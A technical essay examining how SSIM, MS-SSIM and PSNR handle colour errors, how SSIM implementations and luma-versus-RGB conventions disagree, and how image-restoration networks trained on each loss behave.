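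None of the 75 sets included a deliberate change of brightness. The closest was setting the lowest bits of each pixel value to zero, which darkens an image by at most about 8 levels on average. Dosselmann and Yang argue that the popular demonstrations of SSIM, which include a brightened picture and one with altered contrast, are unusual cases chosen to suit it, and that SSIM performs as poorly as MSE without such changes. To illustrate this, they made noisy, blurred and compressed versions of one photograph with SSIM values between 0.45 and 0.50, and judged the noisy ones to look clearly better.

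Their argument probably goes too far, because a score can be closely related to MSE and still follow perception better. Dividing by the local variance makes the same error lower the score less in a busy texture than on a smooth surface, which suits human vision. Wang and Bovik added uniform noise to a photograph and found it severe on the face but negligible in patterned areas, and the map of local SSIM values showed the same difference. Seshadrinathan and Bovik (2008), in *Unifying Analysis of Full Reference Image Quality Assessment*, also found SSIM equivalent to models of contrast gain control, the mechanism by which the visual system adjusts its response to the contrast around a point.

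The link between SSIM and PSNR requires the means to agree, which they do not under a uniform colour bias. The sky of the wrong blue had an SSIM of 0.995 but a PSNR of only 23.9 decibels. If the same flat patch had noise instead, an SSIM of 0.995 would correspond to a PSNR of about 53 decibels. Results on blur, noise and compression therefore give no reason to expect SSIM to follow PSNR when a network shifts colours.

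### Dark areas, edges and invisible patterns

Nilsson and Akenine-Möller tested SSIM on greyscale images, using the original program. They began with plain grey images, where only the luminance term matters. Comparing white with a grey two levels darker gave an SSIM of almost 1. A two-level difference from black is also hard to see, but it lowered SSIM to 0.62. Comparing black with level 26 gave about 0.01, so levels 26 to 255, nine tenths of the brightness range, all get practically the same score against black.

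They found the same imbalance in pictures. In a photograph of the moon, a large change in the surface's brightness affected SSIM less than adding dark text that most people would struggle to see. In another picture, a large drop in the sun's brightness barely affected SSIM, while small differences in dark areas had a large effect.

SSIM also penalizes errors less near strong edges. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared computer-generated scenes with different amounts of noise and found high scores in a wide band along high-contrast edges, although the noise was equally strong on both sides. The scores are high because the same noise lowers SSIM less where the local variance is large. In a window split evenly between areas at levels 40 and 200, the variance is 6,400. Noise with an MSE of 267, which cut SSIM to 0.18 on the flat sky, reduces the contrast-structure term there only to 0.98. Some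 of this is appropriate, because edges do make noise harder to see, but the window spreads the effect several pixels into smooth areas beside the edge.

Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared a ramp from black to white with its mirror image. The structure factor was 0.86 when the ramp was 256 pixels wide and −0.90 when it was 16 pixels wide, although the pattern was exactly reversed in both cases. The wide ramp changes by only one level per pixel, so its variance within a window is small beside $C_3$, and the formula treats it as almost flat. This helps suppress meaningless differences, but it also means that the constants strongly affect the score in smooth skies, even though they made little difference in the original tests.

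SSIM's most extreme failures involve fine patterns. From a normal distance, a checkerboard of single black and white pixels can look the same as a plain mid-grey, but its SSIM is 0.0036 with that grey and nearly −1 with its own inverse. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller also added a fainter checkerboard, of ±6 levels, to one copy of a portrait and the inverse checkerboard to another. They saw little or no difference between the two copies, but many local SSIM scores were negative.

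The checkerboard result depends on how the program prepares the images. In their original test against human ratings, Wang and colleagues first averaged blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and halved the resolution. This step would turn both checkerboards into the same plain grey and remove the problem. The brightness results would stay the same, because averaging leaves a uniform difference unchanged.

Nilsson and Akenine-Möller picked their own examples and judged them by eye on one calibrated monitor, without a panel of viewers. They warn that SSIM can steer neural networks in the wrong direction, but they did not train any. Their tests of plain greys are stronger evidence, because those scores follow directly from the formula.

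### Why SSIM favours full contrast

SSIM does have a clear advantage over MSE for texture. MSE favours fading a texture that the network can predict only imperfectly. Let $\rho$ again be the correlation between the output and the true patch, and $k$ the output's contrast as a fraction of the true contrast. If the means agree and the constants are small enough to ignore,

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\rho k}{1+k^2}$$

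For any positive $\rho$, this is highest at $k=1$, the full contrast. With a correlation of 0.5, halving the contrast would minimise MSE but lower SSIM from 0.5 to 0.4, and a flat patch would score close to zero. Training on SSIM therefore favours crisp texture. If the network cannot predict the pattern at all, the correlation is zero and adding texture does not raise the score. Once the constants are included, it lowers the score.

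### The correct colour is still the best answer

Wang, Bovik and Sheikh required a quality measure to give a perfect score only to an image identical to its reference, and SSIM does this. SSIM averaged over the red, green and blue channels is 1 only when all three match the reference. An image with perfect texture therefore scores higher with the correct colour than with a shifted one, even if only by a few thousandths.

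If the contrast-structure term is 1 in every window, the output and the reference can differ only by a constant within each window. Neighbouring windows overlap, so this constant must be the same across the whole channel, and the luminance term only has to determine one number per channel.

A bias can change slowly across a restored image with very little effect on the score. Suppose the bias in a flat sky grows by a tenth of a level per pixel, or 50 levels over 500 pixels. Within one window, the bias has a standard deviation of only about 0.15 levels, which lowers the contrast-structure term by less than 0.0005. The sky could drift from one colour to another without a marked drop in the score at any point.

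Because SSIM has a unique maximum, an image with the wrong colours cannot score as well as the original. As long as the texture correlates positively with the original, SSIM is also higher with the right mean than with the wrong one. An ideal network with good evidence of a region's colour would therefore get it right. If a trained network does not, the likelier cause is that training stopped short of the optimum because correcting the colour would have reduced the loss only slightly.

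### Several resolutions at once

How visible detail is depends on the image's resolution and the viewing distance. SSIM uses a single window size, so it suits some viewing conditions better than others. *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, 2003) therefore repeats the comparison at five resolutions. The program first calculates the contrast and structure factors on the full-size images. It then shrinks both images four times, each time by smoothing them and keeping every second pixel in each direction, and recalculates the factors after each reduction. The resulting series of smaller and smaller images is called a pyramid.

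The program compares means only at the coarsest level, $M=5$:

$$\text{MS-SSIM}=l_M^{\,\alpha_M}\prod_{j=1}^{M}(c_j s_j)^{\beta_j}$$

The exponents determine how much each comparison counts. An exponent close to zero pulls its factor towards 1 and so weakens its effect.

| Level | Pixels of the original per step | Exponent for contrast and structure | Exponent for luminance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0448 | none |
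| 2 | 2 | 0.2856 | none |
| 3 | 4 | 0.3001 | none |
| 4 | 8 | 0.2363 | none |
| 5 | 16 | 0.1333 | 0.1333 |

The exponents for contrast and structure came from an experiment with eight people, one of whom co-wrote the paper. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik made 60 damaged versions of each of ten small greyscale pictures. Each version was damaged at only one of the five levels, with 12 strengths of damage per level. Each person picked one version from every level so that all five seemed equally bad. The exponents are the averages of these choices, scaled to add up to 1. The choices varied more from picture to picture than from person to person, so a single set of exponents is a compromise.

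The exponent for luminance has a weaker basis. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik set it equal to the contrast and structure exponents at the same level to simplify the choice of parameters. They did not separately measure how much people mind a change in the local mean, and they could not have measured how much people mind a change of colour because their pictures were greyscale.

On the 344 compressed images used to test SSIM, MS-SSIM had a correlation of 0.969 with human ratings, compared with 0.963 for SSIM at half resolution, 0.949 for SSIM at full resolution and 0.905 for PSNR. Halving the resolution was therefore enough to get most of the improvement over ordinary SSIM. The test again contained little that could reveal a problem with colour.

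The small luminance exponent greatly reduces the penalty for the colour error in the sky example. Smoothing and shrinking leave a uniform bias unchanged, so at the coarsest level the luminance terms are still 0.988 for red, 1 for green and 0.996 for blue. Raising them to the power 0.1333 brings all three to 0.998 or above and cuts the average penalty from about 0.005 to 0.0007, so the pale blue sky that turned completely grey scores 0.999.

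MS-SSIM also penalises noise less than SSIM does, but the reduction is proportionally smaller than for the wrong blue. If every halving averages blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, the variance of independent noise falls to a quarter each time. On the flat sky, the contrast-structure term rises from 0.18 at full resolution to 0.47, 0.78, 0.93 and 0.98 at the coarser levels. Combining these values with the exponents gives an MS-SSIM of about 0.68. The noise lowers SSIM about 155 times as much as the wrong blue does, and lowers MS-SSIM about 450 times as much.

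Although MS-SSIM compares means coarsely, its contrast and structure terms still penalise some colour errors. At the fifth level, an 11-pixel window spans 176 pixels of the original image. A small object of the wrong colour barely changes the mean over that area, but it does change the local variation at the middle levels, where the exponents are largest. A bias that extends over a whole sky or wall changes neither the contrast nor the structure within it at any level.

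MS-SSIM also reduces the checkerboard problem. The first halving removes the fine pattern, leaving it only at full resolution, where the exponent is tiny. The checkerboard's score against plain grey therefore rises from 0.0036 to about 0.78. For the two opposite checkerboards, however, the structure factor at full resolution is negative, and a negative number raised to a fractional power is not a real number. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller point out that a program may then return an undefined result. The versions of MS-SSIM used in training can differ from the published formula. For example, Zhao and colleagues used a simplified version.

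### Four kinds of damage with the same PSNR

A worked example shows how differently the scores respond to errors of equal size. It uses one channel of a textured patch with a mean of 128 and a local standard deviation of 20 at every level of the pyramid. Each kind of damage in the table produces an MSE of 100, and so the same PSNR. The blur removes a quarter of the local variance, all of it fine detail that the first halving of resolution would remove anyway.

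The error in the numerator of the contrast-structure formula is 100 for noise, blur and lost contrast. The scores differ because noise adds variance to the output, which enlarges the denominator, while blur and lost contrast remove variance and shrink it. This narrow blur lowers MS-SSIM only slightly because the finest level has so little weight. A wider blur would also lower the scores at the middle levels and reduce MS-SSIM much more. Halving the contrast affects every level equally, and the exponents add up to 1, so MS-SSIM gives the same result as SSIM.

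Measurements on a real picture partly agree with the table. Wang and Bovik altered a portrait in several ways, each giving an MSE of about 308. SSIM was 0.987 for a brightness shift, 0.928 for increased contrast, 0.641 for blur and 0.576 for random noise. The score for increased contrast is much higher than that of the faded patch in the table. Stretching the contrast of a whole picture mostly makes its light areas lighter and its dark areas darker, so much of the error is in the local means, where it lowers SSIM only slightly.

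| Damage | PSNR | SSIM | MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform bias of 10 levels | 28.1 dB | 0.997 | 0.9996 |
| Random noise | 28.1 dB | 0.896 | 0.984 |
| Narrow blur | 28.1 dB | 0.868 | 0.994 |
| Contrast reduced by half | 28.1 dB | 0.821 | 0.821 |

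## How colour enters the calculation, or is left out

Wang and colleagues defined SSIM for greyscale images, which have one value per pixel. Colour images have three, so anyone who applies SSIM to them has to decide how to handle the extra values. Some programs convert both images to greyscale or score only luma. Others score red, green and blue separately and average the results, or combine luma and chroma scores with unequal weights. The same colour error can get very different scores depending on the method.

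### Greyscale and luma

Converting to greyscale and scoring luma are essentially the same calculation. Both replace a pixel's three values with one weighted sum:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

An 8-bit RGB image can contain about 16.8 million colours but only 256 levels of grey, so on average 65,536 colours share each level. If the score is calculated on a greyscale version of the image, replacing a colour with another at the same grey level does not change it. Errors in the red, green and blue channels cancel whenever their sum, weighted as in the greyscale conversion, is zero.

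In the previous section's example, the greyed sky's RGB values changed from 120, 170 and 230 to 140, 170 and 210. These errors partly cancel in luma. The extra red adds 6.0 and the missing blue subtracts 2.3, so luma rises from about 161.9 to 165.6. SSIM is about 0.9997 on luma, compared with 0.995 when averaged over the three channels.

PSNR on luma also misses colour changes that barely affect luma. The sky has a PSNR of 23.9 decibels over all three channels but 36.8 on luma, which would be taken as a sign of good restoration. If a sky turns greyer without any change in its rounded luma, as in the first section's example, its luma PSNR is infinite.

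A loss calculated on luma can even push a colour the wrong way. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial R}=0.299\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial G}=0.587\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=0.114\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y}$$

so the gradient always moves a pixel's three channels in the same direction. In the greyed sky, luma is slightly too high, so all three channels should fall. That is right for red, but green was already correct and blue was already 20 levels too low. If the output pixels could move freely, they would stop at about 137.5, 165.1 and 209.1. The luma would then be perfect, while the MSE over the three channels would have fallen only from 267 to about 256.

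### Colour pairs and a red door

In *Understanding SSIM*, Nilsson and Akenine-Möller show the problem with three pairs of colours. They lowered the red value in one pair, green in another and blue in the last until SSIM, computed after greyscale conversion, was about 0.99. The colours in each pair clearly differ despite this nearly perfect score.

SSIM on luma can stay high despite large colour changes, because the greyscale conversion shrinks the error and the luminance term then gives little weight to what remains. For an area of uniform colour, the score stays at 0.99 or above until luma has fallen by about 13 per cent. If the original luma is 150, that is a drop of 20 levels. To produce that drop by changing a single channel, green would have to fall by 34 levels, red by 66, or blue by 174, which is more than two thirds of its range.

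Nilsson and Akenine-Möller also use a photograph with a red door and red window shutters, taken from a public collection of distorted images. Large areas of both visibly differ between the reference and the test image, but the map of local SSIM scores shows almost no error there. After greyscale conversion, the door and shutters have the same values in both images. The conversion alone hides the error here, so any other score computed on the same grey images would miss it too.

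*Problems using SSIM for image quality comparisons* (Lomont, 2023) shows two recoloured versions of a test photograph that each score 1.000 against the original. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller advise against using SSIM on colour images and prefer a measure designed for colour.

### Separate channels and weighted averages

Scoring red, green and blue separately closes this loophole, because an error in any channel lowers the average. A uniform bias still incurs only a small penalty, 0.005 for the greyed sky. An engineer can increase that penalty by giving it more weight in the loss, but this would not fix the loophole, where the penalty is exactly zero.

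Another method scores luma and the two chroma channels separately and weights them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The weights come from a 2004 paper on video quality by Wang, Lu and Bovik. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that FFmpeg, a popular video program, and Daala, a video compression project, both use them. Luma and chroma together determine the full colour, so every error again affects the score. But the greyed sky scores about 0.9988, a penalty less than a quarter of the one from averaging over red, green and blue, because most of the error is in chroma, which has only a fifth of the weight.

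The result also depends on how a program stores chroma. Chroma values can be negative, so 8-bit formats add 128 to them, which gives a neutral grey a chroma of 128 instead of 0. This offset does not affect MSE, because it cancels when one image is subtracted from the other. It greatly affects SSIM, because the luminance term divides the squared error by the squared means, which the offset changes. With chroma centred on zero, the same weights give the greyed sky a score of about 0.980, a penalty roughly 17 times as large as with the offset. Lomont warns that the luma and chroma channels have different ranges and that averaging their scores "may make a mess".

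Venkataramanan and colleagues also looked for better weights by comparing scores with human ratings on four collections of damaged pictures and videos. They gave both chroma channels the same weight relative to luma, and the best value they found was −0.3:

$$\frac{\text{SSIM}_Y-0.3\,\text{SSIM}_{Cb}-0.3\,\text{SSIM}_{Cr}}{0.4}$$

A negative weight means that a chroma error raises the score, so using the formula as a training loss would reward wrong colours. With chroma stored around 128, the greyed sky would get about 1.007, more than a perfect copy. On one collection of pictures, this formula nevertheless raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.845 to 0.879. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the score and the viewers put the images in the same order.) The correlation probably rose because compression, blur and transmission errors tend to damage luma and chroma together,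 so the fitted formula could use the relation between them without measuring colour errors as such. Venkataramanan and colleagues chose the weight using the same collections on which they report its performance, which makes the gain look more reliable than it is.

The 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 weights had mixed results in the same comparison. On TID2013, a collection of 3,000 images with 24 kinds of damage, including saturation changes, the FFmpeg version had a rank correlation of 0.678, against 0.634 for ordinary SSIM. On a collection of compressed and badly transmitted videos, it did worse than ordinary SSIM, with 0.442 against 0.509. Colour information seems to help more when the test images contain colour errors, although other differences between the programs may account for some of this.

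### Programs that disagree

Lomont found that some programs, perhaps by accident, treat a colour image as a three-dimensional block, so the SSIM window extends across the channels as well as across the picture. The differences between a pixel's red, green and blue values then count as local contrast. Greying a blue sky reduces those differences and so lowers the contrast-structure term. When SSIM is computed on each channel separately, a uniform bias in one channel leaves that term at 1.

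The following table shows the greyed sky's score under each method. In the last row, the window weights the three channels equally, which is a simplification.

| What the program scores | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Luma only | 0.9997 |
| Luma and chroma, weighted 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03 | 0.9995 |
| Luma and chroma, weighted 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, chroma stored around 128 | 0.9988 |
| Red, green and blue separately, then averaged | 0.995 |
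| Luma and chroma, weighted 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, chroma centred on 0 | 0.980 |
| One window across all three channels | 0.908 |

Lomont considers the shared window less correct than separate channels, and it does mix quantities that the formula was not designed to combine. But it is by far the most sensitive to this error. A researcher could publish any of these numbers as "SSIM".

SSIM programs can give different scores even for greyscale images. Lomont ran several on the same altered portraits of Einstein. The original program gave 0.694 to a blurred version and 0.840 to one with scattered specks. An independent program linked from the original SSIM website gave 0.892 and 0.803, so the two programs rank the pictures in opposite order. On a standard collection of 982 images, the other programs he tested differed from the original scores by about 0.08 on average and by more than 0.3 at worst,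 because they did not correctly reproduce the step that shrinks large images before scoring. The average difference is about 15 times the per-channel penalty for the greyed sky.

Venkataramanan and colleagues call SSIM a "bendable ruler" for this reason. The programs they compared use different windows, treat image borders differently, and may or may not shrink the images first. When the programs were applied to luminance alone, the rank correlations between their scores and human ratings on TID2013 ranged from 0.605 to 0.755, and the best programs shrink the images. The MS-SSIM function in TensorFlow, a software package for training neural networks, also did well, which Venkataramanan and colleagues take as strong support for using MS-SSIM as a training objective. But a test on luminance can't show that networks trained this way will get colours right.

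Even a single tool can give the same image different SSIM scores, depending on its settings. *SSIM (Structural Similarity)*, a page about a video-quality tool from Moscow State University, lists eight choices of channel, including luma alone and all of RGB. The tool also has a fast version with a box-shaped window and a precise version with a Gaussian one. On luma, they give one heavily compressed image scores of 0.473 and 0.517 respectively.

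PSNR has a simpler formula, but luma has more than one definition. A newer video standard, BT.709, weights red, green and blue by about 0.213, 0.715 and 0.072. With these weights, the greyed sky's luma PSNR rises from 36.8 to 39.1 decibels. Some conversions also scale luma to the range from 16 to 235. If the PSNR formula still uses 255 as the largest value, the score rises by another 1.3 decibels with no change to the picture.

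*Back-Projection Pipeline* (2021) reports PSNR and SSIM in three versions to match existing benchmarks: luma from Matlab code, luma from Python code, and an average over RGB. *SRZoo* (2020), which collected popular super-resolution networks, found that their published results also differed in how many border pixels the researchers had cropped and whether they had rounded pixel values to whole numbers. It notes that comparisons often overlook such differences. These differences matter less when one researcher scores every network with the same program, but many tables include numbers copied from earlier papers.

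### What researchers score now

The luma convention is old in super-resolution. In *Learning to Generate Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Snell, Ridgeway and colleagues trained an early super-resolution network with MS-SSIM and scored it on luma only. The network's last layer had a single filter, so it produced only a brightness channel, and the luma score covered everything it restored. Current networks usually produce all three colour channels, so a luma score can miss many of their colour errors.

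Many researchers still follow the convention of measuring PSNR on luma alone. *Implicit Neural Representation-Based Continuous Single Image Super-Resolution* (2026), a benchmark of networks that output RGB values, explains that papers usually report luma PSNR on four common test sets (Set5, Set14, BSD100 and Urban100) and RGB PSNR on a fifth, DIV2K. The usual justification for using luma is that people are more sensitive to variations in brightness than in colour and that chroma contributes less to fine detail. This is reasonable for judging sharpness, but a large area of the wrong colour is easy to see even though it contains no fine detail.

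The benchmark follows the same convention in its main results, then scores the networks both ways in an appendix. Luma scores were consistently higher than RGB scores, a difference the benchmark calls an important source of bias that papers rarely discuss in detail. The arithmetic explains why some increase is expected. If the three channels contain independent errors of equal size, these partly cancel in the weighted sum, and luma PSNR comes out about 3.5 decibels higher. The top two networks in the benchmark were never more than 0.035 decibels apart on DIV2K, so combining luma and RGB scores in one ranking would hide the differences between them.

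Other papers from 2026 vary in whether they use luma or RGB. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) states in an appendix that it calculates both PSNR and SSIM on luma, "following common SR practice". *Residual Motion Splatting for Continuous Space-Time Video Super-Resolution* (2026) reports PSNR on RGB but SSIM on luma in the same table, and warns that luma scores are insensitive to faults such as colour bleeding, where a colour spreads beyond the edge of an object. Two of the rival methods in its table have no publicly available weights, so nobody else can rescore them, and only their published luma SSIM appears. This can keep luma scores in use even among researchers who know their faults.

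*Beyond Uniform Restoration*, which covers denoising, haze removal and other tasks, states in a table caption that it calculates both scores on full RGB images. All four papers name their channels, although four are too few to show how common each practice is. Even with the channels named, an SSIM "on RGB" could be the average of three single-channel scores or a single score calculated with a window spanning all three channels. For the greyed sky, that is the difference between 0.995 and about 0.91.

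## What happened when networks were trained on each score

The correct colour always gives the highest SSIM, so the formula alone does not show whether a trained network will get colours wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training the same network several times on the same photographs, changing only the loss. The version trained on MS-SSIM made colours duller. It also scored slightly lower on MS-SSIM than the version trained on ℓ1, which the metric's tolerance for colour errors cannot explain.

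### Three tasks with only the loss changed

The main task combined denoising with demosaicking. Zhao and colleagues used 700 colour photographs for training and another 40 for testing. They imitated a camera sensor by keeping one colour per pixel, adding two kinds of noise and clipping values at the sensor's limits. They then filled in the missing colours by simple interpolation, which gave inputs with an average PSNR of 28.24 decibels.

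The network had three layers and about 123,000 weights, and it trained on patches of 31 × 31 pixels. Each of its six versions used a different loss: ℓ2, ℓ1, two forms of SSIM, MS-SSIM, and a mixture of MS-SSIM and ℓ1. The two SSIM windows had standard deviations of 5 and 9 pixels, compared with 1.5 pixels in the original SSIM formula.

For JPEG repair, they saved the photographs at a quality setting of 25 and used the same network design. For super-resolution, they adapted Dong and colleagues' network to work directly on RGB values and tested it on 17 images. They compared only ℓ2, ℓ1, MS-SSIM and the mixture on these two tasks.

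The same artificial process damaged all the training and test inputs. This can hide weaknesses, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, but it should affect every loss similarly. When they applied a wider blur to the super-resolution inputs, the mixture still had the highest MS-SSIM, although ℓ2 moved slightly ahead of ℓ1.

### Blotches, halos and dull colours

In the denoising task, the network trained with ℓ2 kept edges sharp but left blotches in flat areas such as skies. In super-resolution, training with ℓ2 also left a fine grating pattern around a girl's face. With ℓ1, the denoised sky had no blotches, but in the JPEG task some compression damage remained in the sky and along the edge of a building.

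Training on SSIM left a halo of noise beside strong edges. A wider window left a larger halo, because SSIM penalises noise only lightly when the window includes a strong edge. When Zhao and colleagues tried narrower windows, the edges became cleaner but the blotches returned, probably because a blotch wider than the window changes every pixel value inside it by about the same amount, which SSIM barely penalises.

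MS-SSIM combines several window widths, and training on it removed both the halos and the blotches. But Zhao and colleagues note that it also changed the colour of the sky in the patches they compared. They attribute this to the luminance term and say the problem is worst where at least one colour channel is strong, as blue is in a sky.

The table gives the average scores on the test images, with PSNR in decibels. The first row is for the damaged input, which for super-resolution is a simple enlargement.

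| Training loss | Denoising: PSNR | Denoising: MS-SSIM | Super-resolution: PSNR | Super-resolution: MS-SSIM | JPEG repair: PSNR | JPEG repair: MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (damaged input) | 28.24 | 0.8965 | 27.16 | 0.9603 | 32.60 | 0.9672 |
| ℓ2 | 33.18 | 0.9636 | 30.66 | 0.9816 | 32.73 | 0.9692 |
| ℓ1 | 34.42 | 0.9745 | 31.26 | 0.9826 | 32.96 | 0.9714 |
| SSIM, 5-pixel window | 33.15 | 0.9721 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
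| SSIM, 9-pixel window | 32.98 | 0.9718 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| MS-SSIM | 33.29 | 0.9741 | 30.11 | 0.9817 | 27.66 | 0.9674 |
| MS-SSIM + ℓ1 | 34.61 | 0.9757 | 31.34 | 0.9829 | 33.25 | 0.9734 |

### A JPEG repair that made the error three times larger

The oddest results in the table are for JPEG repair, where the network trained on MS-SSIM lowered the PSNR of the compressed photographs from 32.60 to 27.66 decibels. The squared error tripled, and the average absolute error grew from about 4 levels to about 9. MS-SSIM rose only from 0.9672 to 0.9674.

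In the image-by-image results from Zhao and colleagues, the network lowered PSNR on all 40 photographs and raised MS-SSIM on 32 of them, so a few extreme pictures could not have caused the overall result. The largest drop in PSNR was 8.6 decibels, on a photograph whose MS-SSIM rose from 0.9815 to 0.9817.

Most of the extra error was probably in local means. The error is as large as a bias of about 9 levels in every channel would produce. At mid-grey, such a bias lowers the published version of MS-SSIM by only about 0.0003, whereas random noise of the same size would lower it by about 0.013 in a moderately textured area and by more in a flat one.

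PSNR can't distinguish a colour shift from a general change in brightness, but comparing FSIM with FSIMc can help. FSIM compares edges and similar features, and FSIMc also compares the colour signals. For the MS-SSIM network's JPEG output, FSIMc was 0.0084 lower than FSIM. The gap was 0.0016 for ℓ1 and 0.0014 for the compressed input, and it was wider for MS-SSIM than for ℓ1 on all 40 photographs. This strongly suggests colour errors, although the two scores also handle the channels differently, so the gap doesn't measure colour alone. The visual supplement from Zhao and colleagues leaves the MS-SSIM network out of its JPEG comparisons, so the evidence for this task is numerical.

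### Errors go where they are cheap

A loss can reach its best value at the reference and still lead to wrong colours, because an imperfect network has to leave some error. Suppose that in a flat, bright patch at level 230, a network's noise and its bias in the patch's mean must add up to 10 levels. Squared error is lowest with 5 levels of each. SSIM penalises squared noise about 1,800 times as heavily as squared bias at this brightness, so it is highest with almost 10 levels of bias and practically no noise. Limited capacity and training time force similar, though less tidy, compromises on real networks.

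The gradient shows the same imbalance during training. For an output pixel $q$ with weight $G(q)$ in the window, Zhao and colleagues give the derivative of the luminance term as

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x(q)} = 2\,G(q)\,\frac{\mu_y-\mu_x\, l}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}$$

In the greyed sky used earlier, where blue fell from 230 to 210, this derivative is about 0.0004 times the pixel's weight. For a pixel that is one level off in a flat, faintly noisy patch of the same brightness, the derivative comes from the contrast-structure term and is about 0.033 times the pixel's weight. SSIM's gradient is therefore almost 80 times larger for a one-level speck than for a 20-level colour error. With ℓ1 the two gradients would be equal, and with ℓ2 the colour error's would be 20 times larger. The real imbalance is smaller, because a colour bias shifts all the pixels the same way, so its effects on the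 network's weights add up, while those of random specks partly cancel.

The denoising results fit this account well. In the per-image figures from Zhao and colleagues, the network trained on MS-SSIM had the higher MS-SSIM on 20 photographs and the network trained on ℓ1 had the higher MS-SSIM on 19, with one tie. Yet the MS-SSIM network had the lower PSNR on all 40. Since it left more pixel error for about the same MS-SSIM, the extra error must have been of kinds that MS-SSIM penalizes little.

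*Feedback Recurrent Autoencoder for Video Compression* (2020) gives more direct support from a search on single images, with no network training. The search started from a slightly noisy video frame with an MS-SSIM of 0.966 and adjusted its pixels to lower PSNR as far as possible while keeping MS-SSIM the same. PSNR fell very low, mainly through drastic uniform colour shifts. The paper adds that this helps explain colour faults in the output of its own compression networks. The result shows that MS-SSIM permits large colour shifts, but the search was designed to push PSNR down, whereas ordinary training does not reward such shifts.

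The super-resolution results fit this pattern less well. The MS-SSIM network again had the lowest PSNR of the four, but the gap between FSIM and FSIMc was about the same for all of them (0.0003 or 0.0004). The MS-SSIM network's extra pixel error may therefore have come more from brightness or detail than from colour. A low-resolution input also gives the network fairly reliable colours to start from, although so does a JPEG file at this quality setting.

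### Beaten on its own score

The ℓ1 networks outscored the MS-SSIM networks on MS-SSIM in all three tasks. Zhao and colleagues attribute the MS-SSIM network's failure to clearly beat ℓ1 in denoising to its colour shifts. This is a reasonable explanation for the PSNR results, but it doesn't explain the MS-SSIM results, because such shifts barely affect MS-SSIM. In JPEG repair, a uniform bias would lower MS-SSIM by an estimated 0.0003, far too little to account for the MS-SSIM network's deficit of 0.0040.

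The evidence that ℓ1 did better is weakest for denoising, where the average difference is only 0.0004 and one photograph accounts for nearly all of it. In super-resolution, ℓ1 scored higher on 14 of 17 images, and in JPEG repair on 37 of 40. Returning the compressed photographs untouched would have given almost the same MS-SSIM and much better colours, so JPEG repair, at least, is not a clear case of a network maximising its training score at the expense of image quality.

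One possible reason is that Zhao and colleagues set every exponent in the published formula to 1 during training, to simplify the calculation. This gave luminance more weight relative to contrast and structure (1 to 5, instead of 0.13 to 1), which should have helped the colours a little overall. But it also raised the finest level's share of the contrast and structure exponents from about 4 per cent to 20 per cent, so the training stressed fine detail much more than the evaluation did.

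They also replaced the pyramid, which would have been slow to compute at every step, with five Gaussian windows at full resolution, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels. They calculated the loss only for the centre of each patch. Because the patches were only 31 pixels wide, this training left out the published formula's comparisons over longer distances, which can detect a wrongly coloured object.

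Incomplete training is another possible explanation, and Zhao and colleagues accept it for ℓ2. Their ℓ1 network reached a lower squared error than the network trained on squared error (ℓ2), which could not have happened if the ℓ2 network had found its best weights. They then retrained each network on the other's loss, and both ended with a lower squared error than before. The network switched from ℓ1 to ℓ2 reached 34.77 decibels, the best PSNR in the study. So the original ℓ2 network had been stuck, though the extra training time may account for some of the gain.

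*Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks* argues that poor convergence does not explain the SSIM and MS-SSIM results. Its evidence is the experiment with different window widths, which explains the halos and blotches but does not test whether training reached the best available weights. The ℓ1 network's higher MS-SSIM suggests that it did not, because the MS-SSIM network has the same architecture and could have had the same weights. Alternatively, the simplified loss used in training may rank the two networks differently from the full MS-SSIM score, or the MS-SSIM network may have done better on its training photographs and lost that advantage on new ones. Continuing to train the ℓ1 network on MS-SSIM would help to decide between these explanations, but the switching experiment covered only ℓ1 and ℓ2.

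According to *Deep Slice Interpolation for Reducing Through-Plane Anisotropy and Noise in Head CT* (2026), training with an SSIM loss can become numerically unstable in areas with little variation unless the constants in the formula suit the data. The paper also criticizes the deep learning literature for overwhelmingly reporting successful runs, which leaves engineers who adopt such a loss with few published failures to learn from.

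### Adding ℓ1 to MS-SSIM

To keep the contrast of MS-SSIM without the colour shifts, Zhao and colleagues combined it with ℓ1:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{MS-SSIM}} + (1-\alpha)\,G\cdot L_{\ell_1},\qquad \alpha = 0.84$$

The Gaussian weights $G$ make ℓ1 count pixels at the centre of the patch most, as MS-SSIM does. The researchers chose 0.84 so that MS-SSIM and ℓ1 would contribute roughly equally. They tried only a few other values, and small changes made little difference.

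A modest share of ℓ1 is enough because it keeps correcting a colour long after the luminance term has become negligible. In the blue channel of the greyed sky, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the 20-level error adds about 0.0035 to the loss through the luminance term and about 0.0125 through ℓ1. If the error shrinks to 2 levels, the luminance contribution falls about a hundredfold and the ℓ1 contribution only tenfold, so ℓ1 then contributes about 40 times as much as the luminance term.

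The mixture of MS-SSIM and ℓ1 had the best average on every measure in the main comparison, in all three tasks, including PSNR, which neither loss targets. It even produced higher MS-SSIM scores than training on MS-SSIM alone, which again suggests that the MS-SSIM network was far from its optimum. In denoising, the mixture also beat a combination of MS-SSIM and ℓ2.

The mixture's PSNR gains over ℓ1 alone are modest: 0.19 decibels in denoising, 0.08 in super-resolution and 0.29 in JPEG repair. But they are fairly consistent. In denoising, the mixture had a lower squared error than ℓ1 on 35 of the 40 photographs. The networks that switched between ℓ1 and ℓ2 scored about 0.15 decibels higher still on PSNR, but did worse on SSIM and the other perceptual scores.

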